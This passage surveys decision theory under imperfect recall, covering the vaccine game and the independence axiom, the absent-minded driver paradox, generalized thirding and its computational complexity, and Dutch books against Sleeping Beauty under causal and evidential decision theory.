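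A commenter on the post gave an example of physical interaction. A player enters a room twice, with her memory wiped in between, and presses X or Y each time. X pays \$100 with probability $r$ on each visit. Y pays \$150 with the same probability, but stops paying once it has paid out. She can't tell the visits apart, so she presses the same button on both. X brings in $200r$ dollars on average, and Y brings in

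$$150\left(1-(1-r)^2\right) = 300r - 150r^2.$$

Y is better when $r$ is below 2/3, and X is better when $r$ is above 2/3. At $r = 0.9$, X is worth \$180 and Y is worth \$148.50.

This would violate independence if the chances were equal, since \$150 beats \$100, but the commenter points out that they aren't. Any given visit has a probability of 1/2 of being her second, and in that case Y has already paid out with probability $r$. Y's chance of paying is therefore $r(1 - r/2)$, and with that figure the axiom holds. But the figure assumes that she also presses Y on the other visit. If she pressed X there, Y's chance here would be $r$. So she can't say what pressing Y does on this visit until she has settled what she does on the other one. Calculating her total winnings avoids this problem and doesn't use the probability that this is her second visit.

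### The vaccine game

Dai's own example is about preferences. Someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the clone wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to be immune. Exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does.

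| Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/2 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | 1/2 |

You and the clone are in the same state of mind and will press the same button. A and B each succeed half the time, and C always succeeds, so you should press C.

Now try to reach that answer by weighting locations. Let $p$ be your credence that you are the original. If outcomes are local, button A leads to "I get vaccine A", button B leads to "I get vaccine B", and C is a gamble that gives the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Its expected utility is

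$$p\,u(\text{I get A}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{I get B}),$$

which is an average of the other two and can't be higher than both. No value of $p$ makes C the best button, so it doesn't matter whether a halfer or a thirder supplies it. The underlying trouble is that "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own. It is worth a lot if the other copy gets B, and it adds nothing if the other copy gets A.

Using global outcomes gives the right answer. Button C then leads to "one of us gets A and the other gets B", whoever you are, and its value is $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 1 = 1$, compared with 1/2 for either of the other buttons. But $p$ cancels out of this calculation. Dai concluded that the probability of being at a location needed some instrumental meaning within a larger decision theory. Until it had one, he thought, it was not completely clear what people were arguing about in the Sleeping Beauty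 problem.

In the comments, he also derived a contradiction from the axiom itself. Read $pA + (1-p)B$ as "the original gets A and the clone gets B". Putting first $A$ and then $B$ in the place of $C$ in the axiom gives two statements:

$$A \succ B \iff pA + (1-p)A \;\succ\; pB + (1-p)A$$

$$A \succ B \iff pA + (1-p)B \;\succ\; pB + (1-p)B$$

The two right-hand sides must therefore be both true or both false. In the game, however, the first is false, because giving both copies vaccine A is worse than giving them different vaccines, and the second is true for the same reason. The argument doesn't require a preference for vaccine A over vaccine B, because the two statements imply that the right-hand sides match whether or not anyone has that preference. One commenter's objection that Dai had assumed such a preference, which makes no sense here, therefore fails.

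Another commenter explained the problem by counting. Two players with three options each can produce nine combinations, and an agent could value those nine in any way. Alternatively, one could list each player's three options separately, give each of the six entries a value, and score a combination by adding the values of its two entries. With the shorter list, the probability of being the first player has an obvious meaning, the total weight of that player's three entries. But sums can't express every preference. In the vaccine example, let $v_o$ be the value of what the original gets and $v_c$ the value of what the clone gets. Preferring (A, B) to (A, A) requires $v_c(B) > v_c(A)$, and preferring (B, A) to (B, B) requires the opposite. This difficulty doesn't arise when the values at different locations simply add up, as with Beauty's winnings from separate bets.

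### Replies about amnesia and missing information

Some readers suspected that the exotic set-up was to blame, and one asked for a case without amnesia in which each player exists only once. The commenter cousin_it had in effect supplied one while trying to show that the vaccine game was trivial. Two test subjects sit in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2, and neither knows which room they are in. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and each wins \$100 if they press for different numbers. Both should press "my room number", and cousin_it asked why that was interesting. Dai replied that the paradox had disappeared because game theory allows for interactions between players, and that the probability of being in a particular room never entered the solution. He asked whether such probabilities mean anything if they play no part.

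The game with buttons X and Y doesn't need amnesia either. Two partners who share their winnings can play it by each pressing once, without knowing who goes first. They can agree beforehand that one will press X and the other Y, which earns $250r$ dollars on average and always beats pressing X twice. Pressing Y twice is now best only when $r$ is below 1/3. The threshold has moved because the partners can coordinate their presses and the amnesiac couldn't, but the value of pressing Y still depends on what the other partner presses.

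A different reply was that Dai's world states were incomplete because they didn't specify who you are. Once you add that detail, this commenter argued, each location becomes a separate state with its own utility, and the ordinary theory works again. Someone else called this a refusal to answer, since a mind uploaded to a computer and given perfect amnesia really would not know where it was. But the reply has some merit, because Lewis's centred worlds are such completed states. In the vaccine game, you can give each centred world the utility of what happens to both copies, and the axiom then holds. However, the two centred worlds then have the same utility, so how you divide your credence between them makes no difference.

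Whether the independence axiom holds for locations depends on what the agent wants. Lingens, who cares only about his own escape from the library, still needs a probability of being at Stanford, and his preferences create no interaction between locations because he is indifferent to the other man. Dai's dilemma is therefore a problem for agents who care about how things go overall. Much later in the thread, Dai recalled removing every indexical from updateless decision theory because he found them too hard to think about. This had seemed great until it occurred to him that humans plausibly have indexical values.

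### Whether button C is really a mixture

Years after the post appeared, a commenter compared the vaccine game to a known puzzle about a mother with one car to give away. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and giving it to her daughter, yet she prefers to toss a coin. This seems to violate independence, but one can answer that a fair toss is a different outcome from a bare 50% chance of each child getting the car. Similarly, a true mixture of buttons A and B would give both copies vaccine A or both vaccine B, and would succeed half the time. Button C gives them different vaccines, so preferring it does not violate independence.

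Dai agreed, at least for an agent that follows evidential decision theory and treats its own press as strong evidence of what the other copy presses. He thought he had assumed causal decision theory when he wrote the post. If only the causal effects of your own press count, C seems to amount to a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B, and strictly preferring it violates the axiom. He now suspected that the vaccine game was a stronger argument against causal decision theory than against independence, though the part of his argument about physical interaction might still hold.

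The commenter doubted even the charge against causal decision theory, and Dai said he found the matter confusing. The calculation supports the commenter. Suppose you follow causal decision theory, expect the other copy to press C, and give even odds to being the original. If you press A, the two copies get different vaccines if you are the original, but both get A if you are the clone. The chance of success is 3/4, and it is the same for B. If you press C, it is 1. So a follower of causal decision theory can reach the right answer without violating independence, provided that the outcomes cover both copies. The self-locating probability affects the values of A and B, but no probability would make either better than C.

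### Trade between possible worlds

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the thread, went further than Dai and argued that independence is only an approximation for ordinary uncertainty too, because possible worlds can trade with each other. In his example, a fair coin decides which of two agents comes into existence. Each can produce, say, 1 unit of what it values itself or 3 units of what the other values. Judged before the toss, each can expect half a unit of what it values if both serve themselves, and one and a half if both serve each other. For the trade to work, each agent must be able to tell whether the other would have kept its side.

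One critic replied that this was just a prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds, and that Nesov had given no mechanism for cooperation. Even if the deal works, it doesn't seem to break independence the way the vaccine case does. Each agent's total is still half of what it gets in one world plus half of what it gets in the other, with no bonus for particular combinations. The deal instead undermines the practice of choosing the best act in each world separately. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the most reflectively stable agents may be ones that violate the axiom between worlds.

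Dai asked Nesov what kind of decision theory could handle these cases. Nesov answered that the agent should compare whole strategies, treating each act as part of one global decision. The agent's ignorance of its location then restricts which strategies are available, as it did for Beauty's plans on Sunday. Dai also asked, "do probabilities have any role to play in your decision theory?" In Nesov's replies, they had a role in trade between worlds, where an agent's preferences count roughly in proportion to how likely it was that an agent with those preferences would come to exist. Dai took this to mean that probability helps determine an agent's bargaining power. This probability concerns which world comes about, and Nesov's scheme had no place for a probability of being the original rather than the clone.

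## How self-locating probabilities can be derived from the best plan

An agent that compares whole plans, as Nesov proposed, doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be at each location. Once it has a plan, it can calculate these probabilities from the plan and use them to check the plan one choice at a time. Game theorists worked this out in the 1990s while debating a problem about a driver who forgets which exits he has passed.

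### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this while he is still in the bar.

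His plan has to treat the two intersections alike. If he plans to exit, he will take the first exit and get 0, and if he plans to continue, he will end up at the motel and get 1. He can do better by randomizing afresh at each intersection. Let $p$ be the probability that he continues. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability $p(1-p)$, and he reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. The plan is therefore worth

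$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection would be worth 5/4.

Randomizing helps only because he can face the same situation twice in a single trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by J. Isbell, that an agent who never faces the same situation twice in one run can always do at least as well without randomizing.

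### Revising the plan on the road

Suppose the driver decides to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. He always reaches the first intersection, and he reaches the second on two nights out of three. Over many nights, three in every five intersections he reaches will be first ones. So when he reaches an intersection, it seems natural for him to have credence 3/5 that it is the first.

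He now reconsiders his plan. Let $\alpha$ be his credence that he is at the first intersection. If he is, continuing with probability $p$ from here on is worth $4p - 3p^2$, as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth $p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$. His expected payoff is then

$$W(p) = \alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p).$$

With $\alpha = 3/5$, this is highest at $p = 1/3$. Switching from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet he has learned only what he expected to learn, and he wants the same things as before. If he made this switch every night, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

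Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. The new calculation agrees with the original plan only if $\alpha = 1$, meaning the driver is certain he hasn't passed an intersection yet. They also looked for a plan that he would not want to revise in this way. His credence depends on his plan, since $\alpha = 1/(1+p)$, and the only such plan has $p = 4/9$. It is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar.

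Perhaps the mistake was to hold $\alpha$ at 3/5 while changing the plan that produced it. Commenters on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 post by Dai, tried letting the credence change with $p$. The expected payoff then becomes

$$\frac{8p - 6p^2}{1+p},$$

which is highest at about $p = 0.53$. That is still wrong, and the commenter who did the calculation explained why. The numerator is twice $V(p)$, because the formula counts the payoff once at each intersection, although the driver receives it only once. A night on which he reaches both intersections therefore has too much influence on the result.

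### Changing one choice at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was any paradox, because the driver controls only the choice in front of him. He can expect to reason the same way at the other intersection, but his choice here doesn't cause his choice there. He should therefore treat the other choice as fixed at the planned 2/3 and ask whether changing only the present one would help.

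Exiting now gets him 4 at the second intersection and 0 at the first, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing gets him 1 at the second intersection. If he continues at the first, he reaches the second and follows his plan there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent between the two, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

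If his plan is to continue with some other probability $q$, the advantage of continuing over exiting on this one occasion is

$$\frac{4 - 6q}{1 + q}.$$

This is positive when $q$ is below 2/3 and negative when $q$ is above 2/3. If his plan has him continue too rarely, he will prefer to continue now, and if it has him continue too often, he will prefer to exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein had included a version of this calculation in their own paper and thanked Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that shaped it. They were not sure it resolved the matter. The calculation assumes that the driver will follow the original plan at the other intersection whatever he does at this one. One could instead assume that he will use any rule he adopts now at the other intersection too, and they found both assumptions intuitive. They had no doubt that the driver should commit to the plan he made in the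 bar. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, they explained that they had aimed to point out major problems in the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall.

They also suggested that the driver might give up maximizing expected utility at the intersection. In standard decision theory, a state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's act, but the driver is at the second intersection only if he chose to continue at the first. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* relates the case to problems like Newcomb's, except that the two choices are correlated only because of the driver's imperfect memory.

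The indifference result depends on the credence of 3/5. For a general $\alpha$, exiting now is worth $4(1-\alpha)$ and continuing is worth $2\alpha + (1-\alpha) = 1 + \alpha$. These are equal only at $\alpha = 3/5$. A halfer would reach a different number. On one night in three the driver takes the first exit and sees one intersection, and on the other two he sees both. Halfing splits those nights' probability of 2/3 evenly between the intersections, so his credence in the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Continuing then looks better than exiting, by 5/3 to 4/3, and a driver who always acted on that would end up at the motel every night. (The halfer's position is different under EDT.)

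So the driver can find the best plan without any self-locating probability, and only one such probability lets him endorse that plan when he considers a single choice. Dai points out that if the driver can't randomize, and must either always exit or always continue, neither plan passes this test. A driver who plans to exit must be at the first intersection, and he would get home by continuing just once. A driver who plans to continue is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting would be worth 2 to him on average, while continuing is worth 1. Continuing is still the better of the two plans.

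### The slope of the plan's value

The rule that gave 3/5 is called generalized thirding. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define it for any set of locations that an agent can't tell apart. Let $N(h)$ be the number of times the agent can expect to visit location $h$ if it follows its plan, and let $N$ be the total for all the locations in the set. The probability of being at $h$ is

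$$P(h) = \frac{N(h)}{N}.$$

For Sleeping Beauty, this gives the thirder's 1/3 for each awakening. The driver can expect one visit to the first intersection and 2/3 of a visit to the second, so the probabilities of being at each are 3/5 and 2/5.

CDT evaluates an act $a$ by supposing that the agent does it here and follows the plan everywhere else. Let $U(h,a)$ be the expected payoff of doing so at $h$. The agent doesn't know where it is, so the value of the act is the average

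$$C(a) = \sum_h P(h)\,U(h,a).$$

This value is closely related to how much the plan's total value $V$ would rise if the agent did $a$ slightly more often. $V$ is a sum over every way events could go, where each term is a payoff multiplied by the probabilities of all the choices and chance events that lead to it. If the plan assigns probability $\pi(a)$ to act $a$, then $\pi(a)$ appears in a term once for each time the agent does $a$ along the way.

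Now differentiate $V$ with respect to $\pi(a)$, treating the probabilities of the different acts as separate variables. By the product rule, each appearance of $\pi(a)$ produces a term in which that one factor is missing. Removing the factor at $h$ leaves the probability of reaching $h$, followed by what happens if the agent does $a$ there for certain and keeps to the plan afterwards. A course of events can pass through a particular location only once, so the probability of reaching $h$ is the same as the expected number of visits, $N(h)$. Adding everything up gives

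$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \pi(a)} = \sum_h N(h)\,U(h,a) = N \cdot C(a).$$

The factor $N$ is the same for every act, so the act with the highest CDT value also has the steepest slope.

For the driver, let $c$ be the probability of continuing and $e$ the probability of exiting, so that $V = 4ce + c^2$. The slope for continuing is $4e + 2c$, and the slope for exiting is $4c$. Both equal 8/3 at the best plan. Dividing each slope by 5/3, the number of intersections he expects to visit, gives 8/5 for each act, as before.

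The identity explains why imagining a change to one choice gives the right answer about a plan that governs both. If the driver continues slightly more often at both intersections, the effect is almost the sum of the effects of the two separate changes. The difference is proportional to the square of the change, so it doesn't matter for small enough changes, but it does for a large one such as moving from 2/3 to 1/3 at both intersections.

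*The Forgetful Passenger* illustrates the factor $N$ with a dollar example. A trip passes one or two indistinguishable intersections, going on from each with probability 1/2. At each one the passenger can buy a \$30 ticket that pays \$100 if the trip continues past both. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses \$5 on average, and one bought at the second gains \$20. Generalized thirding assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first, so a purchase is worth \$3.33 on average. If he always buys, he makes 1.5 purchases on average, for an expected total of \$5. Adding up the possible trips also gives \$5, since he loses \$30 with probability 1/2, loses \$60 with probability 1/4, and gains \$140 with probability 1/4.

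The best plan therefore always passes the one-choice test, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved. If some other act had a higher CDT value than one the plan used, shifting a little probability to that act would improve the plan, so the plan could not have been the best. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to many problems with predictors.

If the plan never leads to a situation, both $N(h)$ and $N$ are zero, so generalized thirding gives no probabilities for where the agent would be if it found itself there. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, avoid this problem by working with the slopes directly, without dividing by the number of visits.

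An agent that already has the best plan may wonder why it should calculate the probabilities. Dai asked why Aumann and colleagues had not just told the driver to remember or recompute his plan and follow it. One of his guesses was that the probability of being at the first intersection seems like it should play a role. The identity does give it a role, because an agent with an imperfect plan can use the probability to work out which way to change the plan. But the agent could also work that out from the slope of $V$.

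### Plans that pass the test without being best

Even if no small change improves a plan, a very different plan may still be better. Suppose that Beauty wakes twice, can't tell the awakenings apart, and chooses A or B each time. She gets 1 if she chooses A both times, 2 if she chooses B both times, and 0 if her choices differ. The best plan is to choose B every time.

If her plan is always to choose A, however, she will expect A at the other awakening too. Choosing A now is then worth 1, and choosing B now is worth 0, so she keeps to A. It makes no difference how she divides her credence between the two awakenings, because the payoffs are the same at both. Let $b$ be the probability that she chooses B. Her plan is worth

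$$V(b) = (1-b)^2 + 2b^2,$$

and its slope is $6b - 2$. At $b = 0$ the slope is negative, so choosing B a little more often makes things worse.

The slope is zero at $b = 1/3$, where Beauty is indifferent between A and B. That plan also passes the test, but it is worth only 2/3, the lowest value of any plan. If she kept adjusting her plan in the direction the CDT values favoured, she would end up always choosing B if she started with $b$ just above 1/3, and always choosing A if she started just below it.

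The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues has a version in which the player can tell the two choices apart but forgets what she did at the first. Always choosing the inferior option still passes the test, however far the better option's payoff is raised above 2, so a plan that passes can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. EDT doesn't help in this version, because the two choices are different situations and the player doesn't treat changing her mind in one as a sign that she will change it in the other. EDT does help Beauty when her awakenings are indistinguishable, because she would then expect that if she switches to B at one, she will switch at both.

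Some plans pass the test even though a very small change in the right direction would improve them. One of the 2023 paper's examples is essentially an agent who earns 5 only by choosing L on its first visit to a situation and R on its second, and who can choose C to stop with nothing. If it always chooses C, a single departure can't earn the 5, since that takes both an L and an R. Choosing L and R with a small probability $\epsilon/2$ each would earn $5\epsilon^2/4$ on average, which is better than always choosing C. But always choosing C still passes, because the test only considers the slope of the average earnings, which is zero there.

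Conitzer (2015) uses failures of this sort to warn against inferring credences from payoffs in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* In his game of Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets \$200 if she never presses Right, \$300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and \$100 if she presses it all three times. She expects her other two choices to match each other. If they are both Left, pressing Right now raises her winnings from \$200 to \$300. If they are both Right, it raises them from nothing to \$100. So she presses Right every time and gets \$100, when always pressing Left would have got her \$200. Almost everyone would agree that she should give each day a probability of 1/3, so her credences are not at fault.

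(If she could randomize, the best plan would be to press Right about 15% of the time, for an average of \$221. It passes the local test, but so does always pressing Right.)

Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99% Beauty plays the game as before, and with probability 1% she instead gets \$100 for each press of Left. A Beauty with the right credences still presses Right. A Beauty who has the odds backwards thinks she is almost certainly in the second game, presses Left, and earns more, but her higher earnings don't show that her credence is correct. Similarly, the best plan shows that the driver needs the number 3/5 if he is going to reason one choice at a time, but a further argument is needed to show that 3/5 is the probability that he is at the first intersection.

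The test is reliable in what Conitzer calls additive games, such as Beauty's separate bets on the coin. In these games, Beauty's acts don't affect what happens at later awakenings, and the payoffs from separate awakenings add up. The value of a plan is then a linear function of the probability of each act, so if a small change in those probabilities improves the plan, a larger change in the same direction improves it more. Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest expected total in such games, whereas a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't.

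### The cost of finding the best plan

If passing the test isn't enough, an agent might try to find the best plan directly. For the driver, this takes only school algebra. In general it is very hard, and Tewolde and colleagues measure how hard in their two papers. They are interested in AI agents that delete private data after using it, or that run as many copies, none of which can see what the others have done.

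An agent that forgets nothing can find its best plan in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an agent that forgets, even deciding whether some plan reaches a given value is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues shows that the problem is NP-hard even when it is only three moves deep and the agent can't tell any of its decision points apart. The result also holds, with slightly different limits, for agents that never meet the same situation twice but do forget what they did earlier.

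$V$ is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, and finding the highest point of a polynomial is hard because it may have many peaks. Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem whose plans have exactly the polynomial's values, so finding the best plan can be equally hard.

Finding a plan that merely passes the CDT test is easier. These plans are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of $V$, a standard notion from optimization. At such a point, no act has a steeper slope than the acts the plan uses. An agent can look for one by following the slope uphill until it can't go further. The results below are for approximate solutions. "Very fine precision" means that the permitted error can shrink exponentially as the problem grows.

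| What the agent looks for | Very fine precision | Coarser precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any plan reaches a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A plan that passes the CDT test | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

CLS, short for continuous local search, is the class of problems that one can solve in principle by improving a smooth function step by step until no small step helps. No fast method is known for the hardest of them, but they can't be NP-hard unless a widely held conjecture about NP is false. The result for very fine precision originally covered only problems where the agent could put a lower limit on how often it visits each situation, including the driver and the usual versions of Sleeping Beauty. The 2024 paper measures gains from the start of the game, and its result doesn't depend on this condition. It also notes that allowing a fixed error doesn't make the best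 plan easy to find. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, it is still NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a target or every plan falls short of it by a given margin below 1/8.

Checking a plan is also easy, because the agent only has to compare the CDT values of its available acts, without considering every way of mixing them. With EDT, no comparably simple check is known in general when the same situation can recur, because a change of mind then affects every visit.

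Searching only among the plans that pass the CDT test doesn't make the best one easier to find. The best plan is among them, so deciding whether any of them reaches a given value is as hard as the original problem.

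## How self-locating probabilities combine with causal and evidential decision theory

Thirding gave the absent-minded driver the right answer because he also followed causal decision theory (CDT) and so treated his choice at the other intersection as fixed. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) with the same credences would take her act at one awakening as evidence of what she does at every awakening just like it, and would count the results of them all. The credences that lead to good decisions therefore depend on the decision theory an agent uses.

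### Four prices for one coupon

Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon for $x$ that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She cares about her total winnings over the whole experiment. (The right price would be different if the second coupon benefited a copy she cared less about.) If she plans on Sunday to buy every time, she will lose $x$ on heads and gain $2(1-x)$ on tails. The plan is worth

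$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x,$$

so she should plan to buy at any price below 2/3.

When she wakes up, her decision depends on her credence in tails, $c$, and on how many coupons she counts if the coin landed tails, $k$. She is willing to buy as long as $ck(1-x)$ is greater than $(1-c)x$, so the highest price she will pay is

$$x = \frac{ck}{ck + (1-c)}.$$

A follower of CDT counts one coupon, because buying this one does not cause her to buy another. A follower of EDT counts two, because if she buys now, she can expect to also buy at the other tails awakening.

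| Pairing | Credence in tails | Coupons counted on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| EDT with halfing | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| EDT with thirding | 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |
| Planning on Sunday | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |

A halfer who follows CDT turns down some profitable bets. At a price of 0.60 she never buys, although always buying would earn her 0.10 on average. A thirder who follows EDT accepts some losing bets. At 0.75 she always buys and loses 0.125 on average.

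The thirder mistakenly counts the two awakenings on tails twice, once to raise her credence in tails and again to double what she expects to win. If there were $n$ awakenings on tails, the right price would be $n/(n+1)$, but she would pay up to $n^2/(n^2+1)$. The driver makes the same mistake if he lets his credence change with his plan, and he then continues 53% of the time.

### Why the price does not reveal the credence

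Someone who sees Beauty pay up to 2/3 can't tell whether she is a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT. Betting odds can differ from credences even without amnesia. Suppose a bookmaker sells you a ticket on tails, and you know he will double both the price and the prize if the coin lands tails. You should be willing to pay up to 2/3 for a prize of 1, although your credence in tails is only 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When betting odds and credences come apart* (2006), argue that an agent should bet at the odds that match her credence only under certain conditions, and they reject the assumption that Beauty's credences should match her fair betting odds.

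Conitzer imagines a Beauty who gets her reward immediately, perhaps in chocolate, and cares only about the very near future. She doesn't care about the other coupon, so she will pay the same price under CDT and EDT, and that price reveals her credence. She will pay 2/3 if she is a thirder and 1/2 if she is a halfer. But she doesn't care about her total winnings either, so we can't use them to show that either price is a mistake. Conitzer suspects that a set-up this restricted can't teach us much more than the original puzzle.

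### Dutch books against Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Hitchcock (2004) used one in *Beauty and the Bets* to argue for thirding. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer who follows CDT thinks all of these bets are fair, and would want them on slightly better terms. But she loses 5 overall however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday bet and gains 10 at her only awakening. If it lands tails, she gains 15 on the Sunday bet and loses 10 at each of her two awakenings.

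The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does. Otherwise he could cheat a thirder too, by selling her a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads, and another on Monday that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. She would again lose 5 either way. This works only if the bookmaker knows when it is Tuesday and doesn't sell the second bet then. If Beauty knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse it. Hitchcock's book meets this requirement because the bookmaker could take the same potion as Beauty and still sell his bets.

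Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, raised a different worry about Hitchcock's argument, based on an observation by Arntzenius. A halfer who follows EDT expects to gain 10 on heads but lose 20 on tails, so she refuses the bets offered on waking.

Schwarz objects to this defence in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. In his example, Beauty stands to win \$60 on heads or lose \$40 at each of the two awakenings on tails. For a halfer, accepting has an expected value of −\$10 under EDT. Schwarz says that this measures only how welcome the news of her accepting would be, whereas a rational agent should consider what her act might cause. But a halfer who considered only the bet in front of her would expect to gain ½ × \$60 − ½ × \$40 = \$10, so she would accept every time and lose \$10 on average. The halfer therefore needs EDT to avoid the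 loss, but Schwarz thinks she should not follow it.

Rachael Briggs, in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), proved that two of the pairings are safe from Dutch books: CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why they lead to the same bets. Let $P(W)$ be the prior probability of world $W$, $N_W$ the number of awakenings in it, and $X_W$ the gain or loss from one bet there. A halfer who follows EDT expects to make $N_W$ bets in $W$, so she accepts if

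$$\sum_W P(W)\,N_W X_W > 0.$$

A thirder who follows CDT counts one bet, but her credence in $W$ is proportional to $P(W)N_W$, so she accepts under the same condition.

Briggs also gives a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT, and the coupon can be used to build one. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that gains 0.70 on heads and loses 0.60 on tails, which she accepts. The bookie then offers her the coupon for 0.75 at each awakening. She buys it every time, losing 0.75 on heads or gaining 0.50 on tails. In total, she loses 0.05 on heads and 0.10 on tails.

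### Beauty in coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes up. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book that works against followers of EDT whether they are halfers or thirders.

In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. The researchers toss two fair coins. One decides whether Monday's room is white or black. The other decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. He then offers another bet whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, but never in a grey one. Each of these bets costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

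| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Beauty will accept the bet before the experiment, because it gains 1 on average. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, then grey". Each of the other three worlds contains exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders both give each world a credence of 1/3. In two of the three, Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

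Under CDT, the bet has an expected payout of 2/3 × 33 = 22. It costs 24, so she refuses. Under EDT, however, she reasons that the black room is just like the white one except for its colour, so if she accepts here, she would accept there too. She expects to gain 18 if the rooms are opposites and to lose 24 otherwise:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 18 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 24 = 4.$$

She therefore accepts in the white room and, by the same reasoning, in the black one. Together with the earlier bet, this guarantees a loss of 2.

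Conitzer explains the loss as a kind of selection bias. In the white room, Beauty counts the bets she would make in black rooms, but only in worlds that also have a white room. She has already ruled out "black, then grey", the one world where accepting in a black room would cost her money. Conitzer argues that in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, a halfer who follows EDT makes two mistakes that cancel out. She overcounts the effects of her act in worlds with many awakenings, and she gives those worlds too little probability. In the coloured-room case her probabilities are right, so nothing offsets the overcounting.

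Seeing coloured paper can also have this effect. In Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, the researchers also show Beauty red paper on one day and blue on the other, with a second coin toss deciding the order. On the standard interpretation of halfing, a halfer who sees red rules out the world where the original coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the original coin landed tails in two of them, so her credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she follows EDT and takes buying on red as evidence that she also buys on blue, she will pay up to 4/5 for the coupon. The colour is independent of the original coin toss, so Briggs counts the change in credence against halfing. Conitzer uses coloured rooms instead because some philosophers reject this interpretation of halfing, while the credences in his case are hard to dispute.

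A follower of EDT could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we have reason to think the side matters. He adds that researchers could scan Beauty's brain and tell her that the room's colour doesn't influence her decision. Even if she were only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both rooms, the Dutch book would still work.

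Conitzer's argument doesn't need amnesia either. Two women who think alike could share a bank account, with one waking only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. Conitzer is less sure that a guaranteed loss shows irrationality in a pair than in one person, but he points out that these two have the same preferences. He thinks his argument deals "a serious blow" to EDT, although it doesn't seem to apply when an act is evidence about something other than a similar decision, as in Newcomb's problem.

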